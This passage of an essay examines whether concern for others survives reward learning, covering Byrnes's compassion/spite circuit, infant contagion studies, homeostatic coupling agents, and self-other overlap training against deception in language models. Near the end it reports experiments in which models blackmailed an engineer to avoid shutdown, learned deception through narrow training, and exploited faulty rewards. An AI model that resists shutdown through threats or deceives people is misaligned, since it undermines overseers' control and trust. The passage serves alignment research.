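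A blocked correction would have different effects from an innate reward. Suppose the agent's life became easier, so that its own distress brought only −0.6. With a blocked correction, the agent would spread the change over "distress" and "self", moving both to −0.3, and the value of another's distress would also shrink to −0.3. People who came to mind their own suffering less would also mind other people's less, even though they had learned nothing about others. With an innate reward, the agent's response to another's distress would stay at −0.4.

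Millidge's reply to Byrnes's original comment partly accepts the objection. Millidge agrees that people often do lose empathy with age and experience. Where they don't, he suggests, another part of the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supply a real reward or punishment. Shared feeling would then depend on an extra mechanism. A commenter in *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a discussion of Byrnes's essay, similarly says that only the "potential for empathy" arises without one.

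### Flinching and imagining

Adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach. Byrnes explains this by how little harm a false alarm does. If a movement in the corner of your eye has a 2 per cent chance of being a fist, it is worth tensing your stomach, even though you will do so about 50 times for each real punch. A brain that learns about such reactions should therefore adjust them very little after false alarms. It should learn much more carefully about what to aim for, since mistakes there do more harm.

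This narrows the disagreement. Brief, reflexive contagion could survive on Byrnes's account, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to help.

Byrnes and Millidge also explain hardening differently. Byrnes thinks that people who saw such punches every day would mostly learn to pay attention to something else, because the shared feeling is unpleasant. Millidge thinks they would become desensitized. He points out that if people learned to avoid unpleasant shared feelings, they should also learn to seek out pleasant ones. If ordinary prediction errors drive the learning, pleasant and unpleasant shared feelings should both fade.

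Another argument that shared feeling would survive is that people predict others' actions by imagining themselves in the same position, which may bring on the same feelings. But imagining a feeling doesn't determine how one reacts to it. For example, a commenter describes turning a losing game around at the last minute, picturing the opponent's dismay, and chuckling with glee.

### Byrnes's compassion and spite circuit

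Byrnes still has to explain why people care about each other at all. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he argues that evolution built concern for others into the reward function. It is hard to explain how, because genes can build a circuit that reacts to pain but can't specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will come to represent that your friend Zoe is upset.

In his proposal, simple innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". Other parts of the brain learn to predict this signal, so it also comes on when someone merely thinks about Zoe.

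The signal then turns attention away from the person's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. During that time, any feeling active in the person's mind is more likely to be one they associate with Zoe. A part of the brain that has learned to recognize displeasure from the person's own experience now responds to Zoe's apparent displeasure. This part learns only while the person is attending to their own body, so its response to Zoe never counts as an error, even though her troubles don't hurt them.

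What happens next depends on whether the brain currently classes Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. Byrnes gives no equation, but the idea is roughly

*r* = *afp*

where *p* is how pleased or displeased Zoe seems, *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and *a* is the observer's arousal. If Zoe is a friend (*f* = 0.8), seems very unhappy (*p* = −1) and arouses moderate interest (*a* = 0.5), the reward is −0.4, as in the last row of the table. If she were an equally clear enemy, it would be +0.4, and her misery would be enjoyable. Hence Byrnes's name for it, the "compassion / spite circuit".

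In Byrnes's theory, contagion and concern have a common source, but neither causes the other. The circuit needs only a quick reading of Zoe's feelings to produce concern. If that reading is strong and lasts long enough, Byrnes thinks the observer's body may take on the same state, so that the observer feels as Zoe does. Contagion, the innermost doll in de Waal's model, would then be a side effect of the machinery that produces concern, not its core.

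Byrnes acknowledges that this is speculative. He is confident in the innate detectors and in the brain's ability to learn to predict their signals, but he calls the specific social circuits "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the "thinking of another person" signal might be. The 2026 version is still a preprint, with "a sketch" in its title. He also doubts that psychological experiments could confirm the theory, because he could explain almost any result afterwards. He puts more hope in tracing the connections of the brain's innate face detectors.

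Some animal evidence favours the view that sharing feelings requires an added mechanism. Without the action of oxytocin, prairie voles didn't console others and zebrafish didn't match others' distress. If sharing were the default and special mechanisms only held it back, interfering with those mechanisms should have increased it. However, oxytocin may just make animals pay attention to each other.

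Experiments with simple artificial agents suggest the same conclusion. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the agents shared food reliably only when the researchers linked their internal states, not when one agent could merely perceive the other's need.

### Looking away from suffering

In *Social drives 1* (2025), a later essay, Byrnes uses the term "Sympathy Reward" for the part of the circuit's output that makes a friend's pleasure pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Most obviously, it makes people help, but it also gives them a reason to stop noticing suffering.

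Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.4 when a friend suffers. Helping would end the suffering, but the effort would subtract 0.3 from the agent's reward, while looking away would subtract 0.05. If looking away stops the unpleasant signal altogether, the total is −0.05, compared with −0.3 for helping and −0.4 for doing nothing. An agent that cared only about its total reward would look away. This is the equivalent of personal distress, and the agent behaves like the distressed participants who let Elaine go on receiving shocks.

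Looking away is the simplest method, but Byrnes lists several others that would each change one of the quantities in the equation. People can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, which reverses the sign of *f*, or as unimportant, which lowers *a*. They can persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, which brings *p* closer to zero. Or they can stop seeing the sufferer as a person, so that the circuit doesn't respond. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and that dehumanization is partly a way to escape their own sympathy.

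Sympathy Reward can also go wrong when people do pay attention. It depends on how someone seems to feel, so it favours making them feel better over giving them what they want. Byrnes's example is slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes.

The reward function may itself make it harder to escape sympathy by looking away. Byrnes compares sympathy with a fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, people could escape the feeling by closing their eyes, so the brain needs to send a real negative reward at the thought that a spider is near. Sympathy Reward similarly responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away. Leaving the room therefore doesn't end the discomfort unless one also stops thinking about the friend's suffering.

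This might explain why people who felt concern for a victim still helped when they expected to forget her. They had to decide while they were still thinking about her, when the thought of leaving her in pain was unpleasant. Byrnes also holds that when people associate something with reward, they come to want it for its own sake. Someone could therefore want a friend to be well for the friend's sake, which is what Batson means by altruism, even though a reward in that person's own brain created the wish.

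That doesn't fully explain why people keep attending to suffering when they could ignore it. Byrnes considers this the real puzzle and doesn't think Sympathy Reward solves it. His main suggestion is a separate "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to imagine that others admire one's kindness. He adds that anxiety can hold people's attention against their will, and that love and a general interest in other people may also play a part. If he is right, a reward for others' happiness produces reliable helping only when something else keeps people's attention on suffering.

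### Comparison with infants

Byrnes expects any spillover to appear early in life and then vanish, so infants are an obvious place to look for it. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, which fits this prediction but also fits Millidge's theory and an innate reward. Spillover from crying would itself require some learning, of the kind Heyes proposes.

Infants' reaction to a pain cry hadn't faded by nine months, so the rest of the first year fits a quick correction less well. In *Eight-month-old infants' behavioral responses to peers' emotions*, half of 22 infants made unhappy sounds when another infant cried, compared with 27 per cent when another infant laughed.

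These eight-month-olds showed little sign of having learned to avoid a crying infant. They looked at the crying infant for longer than at the laughing one (69 against 60 per cent of the time, *p* = 0.02) and drew back from both about equally often. However, more than 90 per cent of them drew back from each at some point, so the drawing back may have been ordinary restlessness.

Spillover could last for months if babies rarely get a chance to correct it. An only child at home hears little crying except her own. If so, a baby who lives with several other children should lose the response sooner. Vreden and colleagues report that the infants' households in rural Uganda contained 3.3 children on average, including the infant, compared with 1.7 in the United Kingdom, so the Ugandan infants lived with more than three times as many other children. Yet they showed no clear sign of weaker contagion.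 This is only weak evidence against a correction, because the other children may have been too old to cry much and the two places differ in many other ways.

Two-year-olds reacted almost identically to crying and white noise, perhaps because reward learning had weakened their shared distress. But concern for others grows during the second year. If concern were only a by-product of the child's own distress, the same learning should have weakened it too. Byrnes's proposal of an innate reward avoids this problem, as does the idea that children keep the shared distress and learn to regulate it.

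Contagious crying may also never have been spillover, if something like Byrnes's circuit works from birth. A single test can't tell these possibilities apart, because a baby whose response of −0.5 has yet to be corrected looks much like one with a permanent response of −0.4. The difference would become clear only after both had heard a lot of crying that did them no harm.

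## Artificial agents built to share or care about others' states

The designers of an artificial agent write its reward function, so they know whether they built in a response to another's distress, something nobody can check in a baby's. They can also keep training the agent to see whether the response lasts.

One early robot learned to share a person's emotional state, but its task didn't include helping. Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007), in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*, gave the robot an internal emotional state that changed with events and a face that could show it. A caregiver copied or exaggerated the robot's expressions, and the robot associated each expression it saw with its own state at the time, as babies do according to Learned Matching. It could then respond to a person's expression with a similar state and show it on its own face.

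### Observing a partner's need and being coupled to it

The food-sharing agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* could help a partner or let it starve. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man built them as homeostats, agents that must keep an internal variable in range, in this case energy. An agent's drive *D* is higher the further its energy is from where it should be, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

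*r* = β(*D*_now − *D*_next)

Here β is a constant that sets the size of rewards.

In the simplest environment, one agent (the possessor) has food, while its partner has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. At every step, the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

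Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. One responded only to its own energy. Another could also observe its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. A third couldn't observe it but was coupled to it (affective empathy), so that its drive became

*D* = *D*_possessor + *wD*_partner

with the weight *w* set at 0.5. The last kind was both coupled and able to observe.

A short calculation shows why coupling matters here. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of 2.94 after rounding. If a possessor with high energy passes the food to a partner with low energy, it takes a 10 per cent chance of going low itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. Without coupling, passing the food does nothing to lower its own drive, so it should eat, however clearly it sees its partner's need. With a coupling weight of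 0.5, feeding the partner lowers the possessor's own drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47. For an agent looking one step ahead, any weight above 0.1 would be enough to make it share.

Accordingly, trained possessors without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the partner. Both kinds of coupled possessor sustained themselves and their partners. Those that couldn't observe the partner passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could were more likely to pass it when the partner needed it. Observation therefore matched help more closely to need, but only in agents that already had a reason to help.

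Helping took more work in the other two environments. In the first, the partner was stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food was at the other, so the possessor had to fetch the food and carry it across. In the second, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Again, only coupled agents learned to help.

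In all these experiments, the possessor received its partner's true energy as an input. Animals have to infer each other's states, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, using a small network called a decoder, and then applied the decoder to its partner's expression. The table shows the average episode length in steps for the row of five positions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Agents that could observe saw the partner's expression directly.

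| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observing only | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled and observing | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A partner that started at the ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so agents that only observed did roughly as well as agents that gave no help.

### A weight that learning cannot change

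The possessor learned from experience to read its partner, but it didn't learn to care, because the designers fixed the weight at 0.5 and the agent's experience couldn't change it. Yoshida and Man (2024) state in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, that they put the coupling term in the reward function. Their agents are therefore closer to Byrnes's innate reward than to Millidge's spillover, and they don't show that shared feeling can survive reward learning when the reward function is selfish.

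They also don't show that coupling would work in an agent able to avoid it. The possessor received its partner's state wherever it was and couldn't look away. If it could close its eyes, and doing so set its estimate of the partner's drive to zero, closing them would relieve it about as much as feeding the partner. It could then keep them closed and eat all the food itself, instead of having to feed the partner repeatedly.

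In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) rebuilt the comparison in an agent simple enough to inspect completely. The agent plans ahead but doesn't learn. It judges each plan only by its own predicted state, which its partner's distress affects. In one task, the agent had an energy of 0.55, its partner had 0.20, and there was one item of food. The agent gave its partner the food once the coupling weight exceeded about 0.91. Without coupling, the agent ended at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. With a weight of 0.95, they ended at 0.54 and 0.44.

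Helping stopped when Sanyal cut the coupling, and also when the agent received a wrong value for its partner's energy. As Sanyal acknowledges, coupling was the only way the partner's state could affect the agent's choice, so this doesn't rule out observation leading to helping in a richer system. In a longer task that used more energy, no weight up to 1 was enough to rescue the partner in time, so even a concern that learning can't remove may fail to save the partner.

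An agent that relies on a signal of its partner's need can also be fooled by feigned distress. If a well-fed partner could display the expression of a hungry one, Yoshida and Man's possessor would give it food. This couldn't happen in their experiments because each agent's expression depended directly on its energy.

Their reward does discourage another kind of manipulation. If an agent were rewarded for relieving distress but not penalized when distress began, it could gain reward by starving its partner and then feeding it. Under their reward, the possessor loses as much when its partner's drive rises as it gains when the drive falls again. Because the gain comes after the loss and delayed rewards count for less, the possessor loses slightly overall.

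### Care without an added term

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that care could arise without a special term for others in an agent's objective. The agents they propose would be vulnerable, because damage would impair the agents' ability to look after themselves, and mortal, because they couldn't recover from some states. To survive for long, such an agent should seek empowerment, the capacity to influence a wide range of future states. Other agents can widen or narrow that range, so the agent would often benefit from keeping them alive and able to act. Its sense of self might expand to include others it can reliably coordinate with.

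This is a theoretical proposal without experiments, and I think it has a serious weakness. Care that comes from depending on others should end when the dependence does, as should concern that a child learns only from depending on its parents, and a more capable agent will usually need others less. An expanding self might make care last longer, but it favours predictable, cooperative partners, and a screaming newborn is not one.

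Yoshida and Man's field environment provides a small test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument, since any agent might eventually need its partner to feed it after an accident. Agents without coupling still didn't learn to help. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away was worth only 5 per cent of an immediate one. The argument depends on long horizons, so a fair test would need more frequent accidents or a higher discount factor.

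### Bringing self and other closer together inside a model

Coupling changes what an agent finds rewarding. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) instead changed how language models represent themselves and others. They define self-other overlap as the similarity between a model's internal activity when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about someone else in a similar context.

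For the training, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model itself plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers measured the activity *a* at *n* points in one layer of the network, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ(*a*_self − *a*_other)²

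The researchers gave the model no examples of honest answers. In the main test, a burglar named Bob asks the model which of two rooms contains an expensive object. The model's role is to steal the same object, and its answer counts as deceptive if it names the room with the cheap object. The researchers also tried two scenarios less like the training prompts, a treasure hunt and an escape room.

| Deceptive answers (%) | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
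|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, when asked to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, before and after | 100, 99.7 | 100, 0 | 99.6, 0 |
| Escape room, before and after | 98.8, 59.2 | 98.8, 6.6 | 100, 0.5 |

The change carried over to the new scenarios in the two larger models, but only partly in the smallest. Scores on a general test of ability stayed the same for the smallest and fell by about 5 per cent for the others.

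The result is impressive for so little training, but it is weak evidence of anything like concern. The training prompts and the main test both ask which room to suggest. A model that answers Bob as it would answer itself will name the room with the valuable object, even if it gives no weight to Bob's interests. The overlap measurements are also less clear than the behavioural results. In Gemma, the researchers found no change in overlap in the layers they first examined, and found an increase only when they examined a different set.

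After training, the models still identified where Bob believed an object to be with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. They need to distinguish Bob from themselves, because an assistant that confused its user's wishes with its own would be useless. But Byrnes's argument for unlearning requires only this ability. The models would therefore have the information needed to learn to treat Bob differently from themselves if later rewards favoured it.

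A second experiment comes closer to testing this. A simple agent that knew which of two landmarks was the goal received a reward for luring another agent to the wrong one. The researchers then added overlap training for 10,000 episodes while keeping the reward for deception. The agent came to behave much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. However, the overlap training continued alongside the reward, so it could have kept repairing whatever the reward undid. The next step would be to stop the overlap training, keep the reward and see how long the honesty lasts. I know of no independent test of the method, and the original experiments used simple scenarios and models that are now old.

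### Dispositions trained into language models

Developers more often use documents, example answers and feedback to give a language model a disposition, or tendency to act in certain ways. The following experiments show whether a tendency instilled early carries over to new situations and lasts through further training. They are not evidence of contagion or felt sympathy, because a model may have a considerate disposition without feeling anything.

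In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older versions of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also included careful reasoning about ethics, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1 per cent.

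Training on a quite different situation, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misconduct on separate audits. A model can therefore learn to pass a test of good conduct without changing much elsewhere, so a low rate of misconduct on dilemmas like those in its training is weak evidence of its general disposition.

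Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would last. They trained versions of a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, then gave these versions and a comparison model further reinforcement learning. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the later training was also designed to make models less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards when training encourages this.

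The disposition also seems to belong partly to the Claude character. In one of the dilemmas, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own.

Bad dispositions also carry over to topics outside the training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes models that became malicious on unrelated topics after training on bad advice about one narrow topic. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models given narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits through narrow training. Deceptive lies rose from 34 to 48 per cent of opportunities, while honesty for another's benefit fell only from 80 to 77 per cent.

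A model's earlier training also affects what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same training in good conduct could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

### Comparing the designs

The four approaches put concern in different places, and so each needs different protection.

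| Design | Where concern is placed | What keeps learning from removing it | Looking away | Feigned distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled agents | A fixed term in the reward function | Learning can't change the term | Impossible in the experiments, but tempting if allowed | Would succeed |
| Shared vulnerability | The learned value of others' survival | Continued dependence on others | Risky while the agent needs others | A good model of others might expose it |
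| Self-other overlap | Similar representations of self and other | Continued overlap training | Untested | Untested |
| Trained dispositions | The model's learned connections | Further training in the same direction | Untested | The model can question a claim, but this is untested |

A fixed reward gives the best protection against unlearning, but the agent still has to perceive others' distress, and it has a motive to perceive less of it. Yoshida and Man's decoder partly avoids this problem. It learns only from errors about the agent's own energy, so the reward can't teach it to misread a hungry partner as a full one. Byrnes's proposed circuit has a similar safeguard.

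The agent could still avoid looking at its partner. Designers could remove the benefit of looking away by basing the reward on how the partner actually fares, whether or not the agent is watching. The agent would also get no reward for responding to a false display of hunger. This is easy in a simulation, where the computer records everyone's energy. Elsewhere, someone has to find out how the partner is doing, and the agent may be able to influence what they find.

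Feigned distress is harder to deal with. An agent that often discovers it has fed a partner who wasn't hungry should learn to trust that partner less. But it can then also doubt real distress, and it has an incentive to do so when helping requires a large sacrifice. Designers could train its judgement of who needs help separately, on cases where the answer is known and the agent doesn't have to give anything up to help.

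Researchers can test whether concern survives by copying an agent and giving each copy different later experiences, which is impossible with children. They could let coupled agents accept a small penalty to hide their partner from view, then increase the penalty for helping and count how many choose to hide the partner. For language models, they could take models with and without earlier training in good conduct, train both on tasks that reward cheating, and compare the results. They should run the tests in unfamiliar situations and give the models names other than Claude.

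If a copy's concern disappears, researchers could briefly repeat the original training. A copy that recovers much faster than an untrained model learns has probably kept part of what it learned, as animals do after a learned response is extinguished. If it takes just as long, the concern was probably gone.
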